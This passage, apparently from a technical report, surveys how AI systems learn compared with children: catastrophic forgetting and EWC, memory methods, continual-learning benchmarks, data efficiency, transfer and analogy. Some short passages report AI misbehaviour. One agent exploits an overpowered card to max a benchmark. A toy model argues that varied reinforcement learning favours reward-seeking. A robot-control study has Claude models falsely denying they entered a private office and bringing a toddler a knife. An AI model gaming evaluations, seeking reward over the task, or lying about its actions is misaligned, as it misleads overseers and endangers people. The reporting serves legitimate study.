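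A harder version gave the same two models five labelled crests and asked them to describe 20 others in full, in Japanese. GPT-5.4 got one right and Claude Opus 4.7 none, although both sometimes recognised individual parts. A specialised network trained on 16,000 crests got all 20 right. The volunteers did not take this version, so how well people would do with five examples is unknown. Neither version tested the models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of those models with people on learning a visual concept from one example.

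## Keeping what was learned, and how much data learning takes

A language model that picks up an invented word from its context loses the word when the context is gone, whereas a child may still remember something about it weeks later. The model also needs much more preparation than the child, because it can learn from context only after training on an enormous amount of text. The phrase "learning from one example" therefore leaves open whether the learning lasts and how much earlier learning it required.

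### Why the weights stay fixed

Companies normally change a model's weights only when they release a new version. One reason is that all users share the same weights. If the model kept training on conversations, a falsehood or a private detail from one person's conversation could turn up in someone else's. Developers would also have to keep repeating their safety tests, since any update could change the model's behaviour.

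The oldest reason is a technical problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains only on new material tends to lose what it could do before. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums that involve adding one, then sums that involve adding two. The network quickly lost the first set as it learned the second.

A network with only two weights can show how this happens. Suppose it predicts the charge for posting a parcel. Its prediction is the first weight for an ordinary parcel and the sum of both weights for a fragile one. In the first task, all the parcels are ordinary and cost £10 to post, so training sets the first weight to 10 and leaves the second at 0.

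In the second task, all the parcels are fragile and cost £16. The network predicts £10, which is £6 too low. Both weights affect the prediction equally, so training raises them equally, to 13 and 3. The network now predicts the right price for fragile parcels but predicts £13 instead of £10 for ordinary ones. The second task contains no ordinary parcels, so training on it doesn't reveal the mistake. Weights of 10 and 6 would have given the right price in both tasks.

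Mixing some ordinary parcels into the second task would lead the network to those weights. This remedy, called replay, works well, but the developer has to keep old examples and spend time training on them again.

### Elastic weight consolidation

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published a remedy that needs no old examples while the network learns the new task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters to the old task, and then penalises changes to the important ones. If θ* stands for the weights after task A, training on task B minimises

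L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, λ sets how strongly to protect task A, and Fᵢ is the importance of weight i. The importance comes from a statistical quantity called Fisher information:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ*) / ∂θᵢ)²

The average is over the inputs x of task A and outputs y drawn from the network's own predictions. Fᵢ is large if a small change in weight i would alter those predictions a lot. The penalty follows from Bayes' rule, with what the network learned from task A serving as the prior for task B. EWC approximates this prior with a bell curve centered on θ* that is narrower for more important weights.

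In the parcel example, with the usual squared error, the first weight has an importance of 1. The second has an importance of 0, because it had no effect on ordinary parcels. Moving the weights to 13 and 3 now adds a penalty of (λ/2) · 1 · 3² = 4.5λ, while moving them to 10 and 6 adds none.

| | First weight | Second weight | Ordinary parcel | Fragile parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first task | 10 | 0 | £10 | £10 |
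| After ordinary training on the second | 13 | 3 | £13 | £16 |
| After training on the second with EWC | 10 | 6 | £10 | £16 |

Real networks rarely have weights with no importance. Each new task constrains more of them, which leaves less room for learning. The bell curve is also accurate only near θ*. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, EWC preserved much more than ordinary training did, but the network still scored lower than ten separate networks would have. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) lists other remedies from the same period, including replay and adding new parts to the network.

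### Memory outside the weights

Most current systems avoid catastrophic forgetting by keeping the weights fixed and storing what the model has learned in the harness. The simplest method is to keep the whole history in the context. This loses nothing until the context is full, but the model has to process more and more text, and old material can mislead it when circumstances change.

Many harnesses therefore use compaction, in which the model writes a summary to replace the earlier text when a session gets long. The summary keeps the gist, but any detail it omits is lost unless the model has saved it elsewhere. Notes in a file last from one session to the next, and a user can read, correct or delete them. But they contain only what the model wrote down, and a wrong note can mislead the model for as long as it stays in the file.

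A fourth method, retrieval, stores many records and adds to the context only the few that best match the current task. The store can be far larger than any context, but a record is useless if the search misses it. All four methods suit facts and explicit advice better than skills that are hard to put into words, such as a good player's feel for a chess position.

### Measuring improvement with experience

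In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new memories. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether a system gets better at a job by doing it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six sequences of related problems, on subjects ranging from software to disease outbreaks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The table names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more if it uses fewer, so remembering these quirks can raise its score. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

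A strong model might do well at this without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, with and without its memory of earlier problems, and calculate

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The table gives the average gains across the six sequences.

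| How the system remembers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notes that the model rewrites | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Retrieval of ten stored memories (Mem0) | – | 20.2% | – |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | – | 8.6% | – |
| Coding agent with compaction | 23.9% | 14.6% | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this only in part. With GPT-5.4, retrieval gained as much as the full history, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notes gained slightly more. Most of the figures also have margins of error between 2.5 and 9 points. The sequences are at most 90 problems long, which favours keeping everything, because a full history would not fit in the context after months of work.

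It is more certain that all the gains were small. On three of the six sequences, even the best system hardly benefited from experience. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after being told their answers were wrong. Sonnet's notes helped it most when the environment had just changed, but Sonnet was slower to take in new information afterwards.

These models date from early 2026, and Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* suggests that newer ones learn better. The benchmark uses an obscure card-based board game. A model plays the opening part ten times and can achieve up to 21 objectives each time, but it has to discover what they are. Only the better of its last two playthroughs counts. Compaction happens repeatedly, so the model needs notes to keep specific information.

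In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs. An outside audit found that the agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. To measure learning separately from skill, Epoch AI began subtracting the score a model gets with only two playthroughs in total. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models achieved two or three more.

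A high score on this benchmark does not by itself show learning. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans. The human comparison is also imperfect, because Epoch AI measured participants' learning against their own first two playthroughs, which they knew would not count. Thirteen people completed the experiment, and the best reached all 21 objectives.

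Keeping more context did not always improve memory either. Compacting the context at 250,000 tokens (fragments of text) instead of near the context limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 12. What a harness retains also affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, covers professional work. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. To pass a level, the agent must meet all of its requirements, of which there are 27 on average. In one task, the agent first works out which bug fixes a team's chip design needs, then adapts and tests the fixes, and finally writes a notice for customers that draws on those tests.

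The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of the levels with one submission for each. It passed 47.7% when it could revise failed work after feedback, but completed all five levels in only 28 of the 120 tasks. The researchers present this as evidence that sustained learning is difficult, but requiring a pass on all five levels makes low completion rates likely anyway. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each level would complete all five only about a third of the time. In the run with feedback, Opus 5 passed between 66% and 85% of the tasks that reached each later level. Its pass rate did not decline steadily, though the tasks that got that far were probably easier.

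The benchmark also lacks a comparison with agents whose memory is reset before each task, which *Continual Learning Exam* itself describes as the way to isolate what retained knowledge contributes. The benchmark's scores therefore measure success at long, connected jobs more than learning. The harness also affects the scores. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels with the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% with OpenClaw, though better memory may be only part of the reason.

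### Changing a few of the weights

None of these three benchmarks tested a system that changes its weights as it works. LoRA, a common method for updating a model, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues tested an alternative, sparse memory finetuning, on a model with a large bank of memory slots. The method updates only the slots that new material activates much more strongly than ordinary text does.

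After the researchers taught the model new facts, its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% with training of all the weights, 71% with LoRA and only 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which taught the new facts equally well. The model was far smaller than a frontier model. Knowledge stored in the weights takes up no context, and weights can also store skills that are hard to describe in a note. But users can't read or delete that knowledge as easily as a note, and some older knowledge is still lost.

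Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers continual learning from experience essential to intelligence. But as of December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as people use it. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex rely on set procedures for storing memories and skills. Laboratories disclose little about how their products work, so one could be updating weights without saying so.

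### A child's words and a model's tokens

*BabyBabelLM* (2026), a collection of child-sized training texts in 45 languages, aims to match the language that a person encounters from birth until acquiring a native language. It sets this at the equivalent of about 100 million English words. Large language models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. An English token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so

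15 × 10¹² tokens × 0.75 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³ words

1.1 × 10¹³ / 10⁸ ≈ 110,000

The model was trained on about 100,000 times as many words as the child had heard. Someone who heard ten million words a year would need more than a million years to hear that many. A model trained on one trillion words would still have had 10,000 times as many as the child.

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Its main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. Since 2025 the rules have limited repetition, so a model that uses the full word limit can go through its text only about ten times. The most recent full results seem to be in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, November 2025).

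The models did best on grammar. In a test called BLiMP, the model gets two nearly identical sentences and must assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. Some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. On broader tests of language understanding, they scored below both Llama and people.

In the 100-million-word track, no new model beat the overall average of 43.5 scored by the best version of the 2024 winner. In the 10-million-word track, two new models reached 42.3, compared with 37.4 for the best earlier design. That is close to the best 100-million-word score, but the average includes measures of how closely a model's behaviour resembles people's. On the language tasks alone, the gap was wider, with best scores of 63.0 for 100 million words and 58.3 for 10 million. Changes to the network design or the training objective helped most.

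Charpentier and colleagues also considered testing the models by putting instructions or examples in the context, but the ability to learn from context did not develop reliably from so little text. They point out that induction heads, the copying components that Olsson and colleagues linked to in-context learning, appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children can learn a word from one brief exchange long before they have heard 100 million words, but text-only networks have not yet acquired a comparable ability from that much language.

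The 2026 BabyLM challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on BLiMP in that track in May was 80.75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Evolution and the senses

Counting only words may be unfair to the models, because children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that this input far exceeds any collection of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes by sight. Llama 3's training text, at about four bytes a token, comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes.

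But bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner can use. One moment of vision is almost the same as the next, and most of what a child sees is unrelated to what people are saying. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so learning language does not require the visual input that makes the total so large, though these children still have touch, hearing and other people to learn from.

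Adding pictures has not yet closed the gap for machines. In the 2025 BabyLM challenge, the one new model trained on both images and text scored below the older designs. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirmed earlier findings that such models tend to do worse on language-only tasks. But this is weak evidence against the sensory argument, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling a cup while a parent talks about it. The programme for *The BabyVLM Workshop* at NeurIPS (2026) includes the launch of a competition for models that learn from more than text.

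Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the brain that a child starts with, so evolution could count as training data too. The usual reply is that very little of that experience could have been passed on as stored knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. Llama 3's training text was about 80,000 times larger, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body. Evolution could therefore have supplied a brain layout, a way of learning and some useful priors, but not a large store of facts, which makes it more like designing a network than training one.

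This reply does not fully answer the objection. A short description can come from a very long search, and good priors can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, as BPL's knowledge of pen strokes did with written characters. The ratio of 100,000 to one measures how much more text the model received, but not how much of that difference comes from the child's better starting point.

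## Using what was learned on one task in another (transfer)

Earlier learning is only useful to the extent that it helps with something new. Transfer is the effect of learning one task (the source) on performance or learning speed in another (the target). To measure it, a researcher trains two copies of the same learner on the target task, after giving the source task to only one of them. If A₀(n) is the score after n target examples without the source task, and A₁(n) is the score with it, then

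gain(n) = A₁(n) − A₀(n)

The researcher can also fix a score a and count the target examples that each copy needs to reach it:

examples saved(a) = N₀(a) − N₁(a)

Transfer is positive when these numbers are above zero and negative when they are below it.

Suppose a model has to read delivery dates from British order forms. One copy has already learned to read Irish forms, another has learned to read American ones, and a third has had no such practice. The scores in this example are invented.

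| British forms in training | No earlier task | Irish forms first | American forms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 80% | 45% |
| 400 | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 93% | 90% |

After training on 100 British forms, the model scores 20 points higher if it practised on Irish forms first. With that practice it reaches 80% after 100 British forms instead of 400. Practising on American forms first lowers the score by 15 points, because Americans write the month first and the model reads 03/04 on a British form as 4 March instead of 3 April. The American practice probably also taught the model where on a form to look for a date, so the harm from the date order is probably larger than 15 points.

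Both effects shrink as the model sees more British forms, and real systems show the same pattern. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on a model that learned both to understand and to generate images. Practice at generating images added 5.0 points to its understanding score when it had one million understanding examples, but only 0.4 points when it had seven million. The paper also cites negative transfer in a model called Janus, where combining the two tasks lowered understanding scores by an average of 4.4 points when both used the same image encoder. The loss disappeared when each task had its own encoder.

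### Near and far transfer

Moving from Irish to British forms is near transfer, because the two tasks share most of their parts. Far transfer is between tasks with little in common on the surface, such as chess and arithmetic. There is no agreed scale of distance for telling near transfer from far transfer.

People are not very good at far transfer either. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that they improved much less at judging other shapes and sizes. In 2017 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on chess, music and memory training. They found almost no benefit for unrelated skills in the better-designed studies, which compared the trainees with people who had taken up another new activity.

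The hard part of transfer is often noticing that old knowledge applies. In a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, people had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a ray strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people found it unaided. About 30% found it when they had just read a story about a general who split up an army and sent the parts down separate roads to a fortress. When the experimenters told readers that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%.

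Broad education seems to transfer better than narrow training. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. Psychologists disagree about whether the gain is in general ability or in many separate skills. Most people would fail to transfer a narrow skill to a distant task, so a fair test of machines would not require it.

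### Pretraining as transfer

Nearly all current AI systems depend on transfer from pretraining, the initial training on the very broad task of predicting text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. A small adjustment is often enough because the weights already represent most of what the new task requires. In 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder fine-tuned a pretrained model to classify texts. With 100 labelled examples, it did as well as a model trained from scratch on 100 times as many.

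Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI studied how this saving grows. In 2021 they pretrained models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code, then worked out how much extra code a model without pretraining would have needed to do equally well. When code was scarce, the saving D followed

D = k · F^0.18 · N^0.38

where F is the amount of code used in fine-tuning, N is the number of weights and k is a constant. A model ten times larger gets 10^0.38, or about 2.4, times as much benefit from the same pretraining. Transfer therefore improves with size even if nobody changes the method. With plenty of code, however, some small pretrained models did worse than models that had never seen English, because pretraining had left their weights in a state that adapted poorly.

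It is also hard to establish that a target task is new, because the pretraining data is so broad that it may have included something similar even if it did not include the test questions. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed how much familiarity can matter by asking GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better in 2024 but was still sensitive to this difference. Some newer benchmarks try to avoid the problem by using games invented for the test.

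### Does practice at mathematics help elsewhere?

After pretraining, developers now train models heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. They mainly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

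Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared the two in 2025 using Llama 3.2 Vision, an open-weight model with 11 billion weights. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The table gives results for the versions of the tasks described in words.

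| Test with changed rules | Before this training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card arithmetic (problems solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced severe negative transfer because the model had learned to use the old rules even when told the new ones. Reinforcement learning produced modest gains, but changing the value of a king only tests near transfer, which is transfer between very similar tasks.

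In 2025, researchers at Nvidia tested transfer between less similar tasks, from mathematics to programming. They trained a model with 14 billion weights by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Its score rose by 17.2 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and by 5.8 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Further training on code alone improved its programming but barely changed its mathematics performance. Also in 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised learning. The reinforcement learning copy also improved on other kinds of task, while the supervised copy often lost general abilities.

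Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found in 2025 that how much a model forgot depended on how far training moved its answers from the ones it used to give. Reinforcement learning tends to move them less because the model learns from its own attempts. The reward itself may not be the reason reinforcement learning preserves old skills. In a small experiment, supervised examples chosen to stay as close as possible to the model's existing answers preserved those skills even better.

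It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning adds skills or mainly brings out existing ones. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) cites analyses in which reinforcement learning changed only a small share of a model's weights and narrowed the range of answers the model gave. If a model could already solve a programming problem once in 50 attempts, training on mathematics might make it more careful and raise its success rate without teaching it any programming. That would still be useful transfer, but it would depend on skills the model had learned in pretraining. All these comparisons used models far smaller than the frontier models of late 2026, which are also trained on a much wider mix of tasks.

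### Why varied practice favours general strategies

The mix of tasks a model is trained on may affect what it learns. On December 3, 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for explaining why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

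A toy calculation, much simpler than any real training run, shows why this could happen. Suppose a model gets ten rounds of practice, divided equally among its environments. Each environment has a trick that works only there, and one general strategy works everywhere. Each trick starts with a weight of 100 and the general strategy with a weight of 1, meaning the model is initially 100 times as inclined to use the trick. Every round doubles the weight of the general strategy and of the trick that works in that round's environment.

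| Environments | Rounds in each | Weight of each trick | Weight of the general strategy | How often the model uses the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 102,400 | 1,024 | 1% |
| 2 | 5 | 3,200 | 1,024 | 24% |
| 5 | 2 | 400 | 1,024 | 72% |
| 10 | 1 | 200 | 1,024 | 84% |

The general strategy benefits from all ten rounds however they are divided, while each trick benefits only from its own rounds. The calculation overstates how quickly the general strategy would spread at first, because real training reinforces only what the model tries, and the model would seldom try a rare strategy.

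This seems like a way to get far transfer, but the general strategy a model learns may not be one that developers want. Van der Weij and colleagues give the example of reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will score highly and does that. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough. One reader of *Physics of RL* replied that arithmetic probably also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. If both spread for the same reason, we can't tell which of them a model has learned from its success on a wide range of tasks. Neither toy model shows how much variety would produce the effect in a frontier system.

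### Facts that work in one direction

Transfer can also fail between two uses of a single fact. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" may not learn "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who composed a certain piece of music. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the model could supply the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

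GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%. The likely reason is that learning to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is" adjusts the model's weights for that word order, without making "Tom Cruise" a more likely answer to a question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

Models can fail to reverse a fact stored in their weights, but they have little trouble reversing one in their context. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this ability to fix the problem. They had a model read the training documents in its context and write out what followed from them, including the reversed facts, then added those sentences to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from almost zero to nearly as high as when the documents were in the context. Because the method works by adding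 the reversed facts to the training data, a model without such training can still fail. The original celebrity questions are no longer a good test, because so many web pages now discuss Tom Cruise's mother.

In an August 2026 experiment, Qiu and colleagues looked for a similar gap between seeing and drawing in BAGEL, an open-weight model that can both describe and generate images. They gave each of 56 three-dimensional objects a meaningless invented name. They taught the model each name in one direction only, by training it either to draw the object from its name or to describe pictures of the object. Since the model got no examples in the other direction, any ability there had to transfer from the direction it was trained in.

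| Training | Picks the right name from four | Draws the right object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 3.9% |
| Drawing only | 52.0% | 65.3% |
| Describing only | 98.9% | 36.0% |

Guessing would give 25% for the names and about 4% for the drawings. To compare the two directions, the researchers divided the gain from indirect training by the gain from direct training:

transfer rate = (A_cross − A_base) / (A_direct − A_base)

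The averages in the table give (52.0 − 24.3) / (98.9 − 24.3), or about 0.37, for drawing to naming, and about 0.52 for describing to drawing. The paper reports 0.36 and 0.54, and the difference between them is within the margin of error.

The two kinds of training did produce different results when the researchers removed the list of four names. The model that had learned by drawing gave the right name 14.1% of the time, the same as a model with no training, while the model that had learned by describing did so 93.8% of the time. Learning to draw an object had enabled the model to recognise its name but not to come up with it. Many tests of image understanding are multiple-choice and would not have revealed this difference.

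Whether a concept transferred depended on where in the network it entered. BAGEL processes its input through 28 layers in order. When the researchers inserted a new concept at layer 7, the model could draw it, but inserting it at layer 14 or later had no effect. They think this is because a concept must enter early enough in the part of the computation that both tasks use. In three other models, concepts transferred only if the image-understanding component encoded what images mean and not just how they look. The usual way of teaching BAGEL to draw a new object reduced its general ability to draw from text by 41%. A method that brought the model's internal representations of the name and the picture closer together partway through the network reduced it by only 0.1%.

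### From words and pictures to physical action

Robots are a way to test whether knowledge from text and images carries over to movement. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Such models turn camera images and instructions into movements. The company tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), a second model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers with 96% success.

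This is good evidence of near transfer. 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that the model improved markedly after a few weeks of additional training and lost little when it moved to the real line. The result is not evidence that the model could do factory work it had never practised. Apptronik says it collects training data for the Gemini Robotics models at customers' sites, including Mercedes-Benz. The companies did not disclose the number of trials, so 96% could mean 24 successes out of 25. An earlier version, Gemini Robotics 2, showed transfer between robot bodies. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that it could adapt to a new machine in a few hours.

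Language models not built for robots have to transfer what they learned further. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which such models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

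The results varied greatly by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Knowledge that a model can put into a plan or a program seems to have transferred best. The scores also include what the models learned in five rounds of practice, and success in a simulation may not carry over to a real kitchen.

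Other tests give mixed results on whether general models have overtaken specialised ones. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did better than robot-specific models at following instructions and understanding space on a simulated benchmark called RoboColiseum. But all four trailed a specialised model at complex handling, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it, then succeeded when told to hold the handles. Like Gick and Holyoak's readers, it could use the idea once somebody pointed it out. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks language models first and second on its index, ahead of every specialised design. It credits the recent progress to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude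 Fable 5.2, which are newer than the models in the RoboColiseum test.

Good behaviour may transfer less well than skill. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't show how often the models would fail in ordinary use. The models often failed to understand their surroundings, which could explain the knife but cannot explain the false denials.

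## Inferring a rule from a few examples (abstraction)

Gick and Holyoak's readers could use the general's plan against the tumour only when they saw what his army and the doctor's rays had in common. This kind of abstraction often works through analogy, which matches the parts of two cases that play the same role. The small groups of soldiers correspond to the weak rays, and the fortress to the tumour.

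The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented a small test of analogy that uses strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?

| Answer | Rule behind it |
|---|---|
| ijl | Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet |
| ijd | Replace the last letter with d |
| ijk | Replace every c with d |
| abd | Replace the whole string with abd |

All four rules turn abc into abd, so the example doesn't determine which one to use, just as one example didn't settle the meaning of "gavagai". Most people answer ijl. They see abc as a run of the alphabet and the change as a step to the next letter, and they can see ijk the same way. The other rules depend on particular letters. The preference for ijl, like the shape bias, is a preference about which features matter, so ijd is defensible too.

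The preferred rule fails on xyz, because no letter follows z. Some people treat the alphabet as a circle and answer xya. Others notice that abc starts at one end of the alphabet and xyz finishes at the other, so they swap "last" for "first" and "next" for "previous", which gives wyz. The natural answer for ppqqrrss is ppqqrrtt, but only if the solver treats each pair as a single letter. Hofstadter called such substitutions conceptual slippage.

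### Early programs for analogy

Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed attempts to build machines that can do this. The Structure-Mapping Engine, from the 1980s, receives two situations as lists of logical statements, such as planets revolving around the sun and electrons revolving around a nucleus. It pairs up their parts and scores each set of pairs. Shared relations count for more than shared attributes such as colour, and relations between relations (attraction causes revolution) count most. As part of a larger system, the engine solved 56 of the 60 problems in a standard Raven's test. But people had already divided the drawings into objects, and programmers had listed the attributes and relations to look for. Mitchell objects that deciding how to describe the two situations is a large part of making an analogy, and the engine doesn't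 do it.

Copycat, which Hofstadter and Mitchell built for the letter problems, works out the description and the analogy together. Many small agents propose structures, such as "these two letters form a group". A successful proposal activates the concept behind it, which sends out more agents to look for other instances. A number called the temperature measures how incoherent the current description is. The agents act almost at random when the temperature is high and more predictably as it falls. Copycat can adapt its concepts to fit new strings, but Hofstadter and Mitchell supplied all of them by hand, and it cannot learn others.

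Neural networks learn their own concepts but need many examples, so researchers wrote software to generate puzzles similar to Raven's. One network trained on 1.2 million of them and then solved 63% of new ones, where guessing would give 12.5%. On a more varied collection called RAVEN, the same design solved 15%. RAVEN was flawed because its designers had made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right answer, so the right answer was the one that shared the most with the others. Another team trained a network on the eight answers without the puzzle, and it chose correctly about 90% of the time.

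Mitchell concluded that accuracy alone can mislead, and that no AI system came close to forming humanlike abstractions. The second conclusion predates the reasoning models that later greatly changed the scores. Mitchell also questioned whether training on huge numbers of test puzzles made sense, since a person who prepared that way would invalidate the test.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

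François Chollet had made a similar complaint in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can buy almost any level of skill at one task with enough practice or built-in knowledge, so skill alone reveals little about intelligence. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over the scope of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

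The scope is the range of tasks one wants to measure. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a solution that the learner must still work out after finding the simplest rule that fits its training examples. It is zero if that rule solves the new case, as "replace the last letter with the next one" does for ijk. It is higher for xyz, because no letter follows z. Priors are the share of the solution that the learner had before it started learning. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning, including any it fails to absorb, so a learner that needs the same lesson twice has used more experience.

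Suppose three systems reach the same skill (1) at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The numbers are invented.

| System | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from a few examples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Learns from long practice | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Has most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

An ordinary skill test would rate them equally. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, because Chollet defines its terms using the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. The formula is mainly useful as a guide to test design. A good test should set tasks that nobody can prepare for, give few examples and require little prior knowledge.

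### The ARC puzzles

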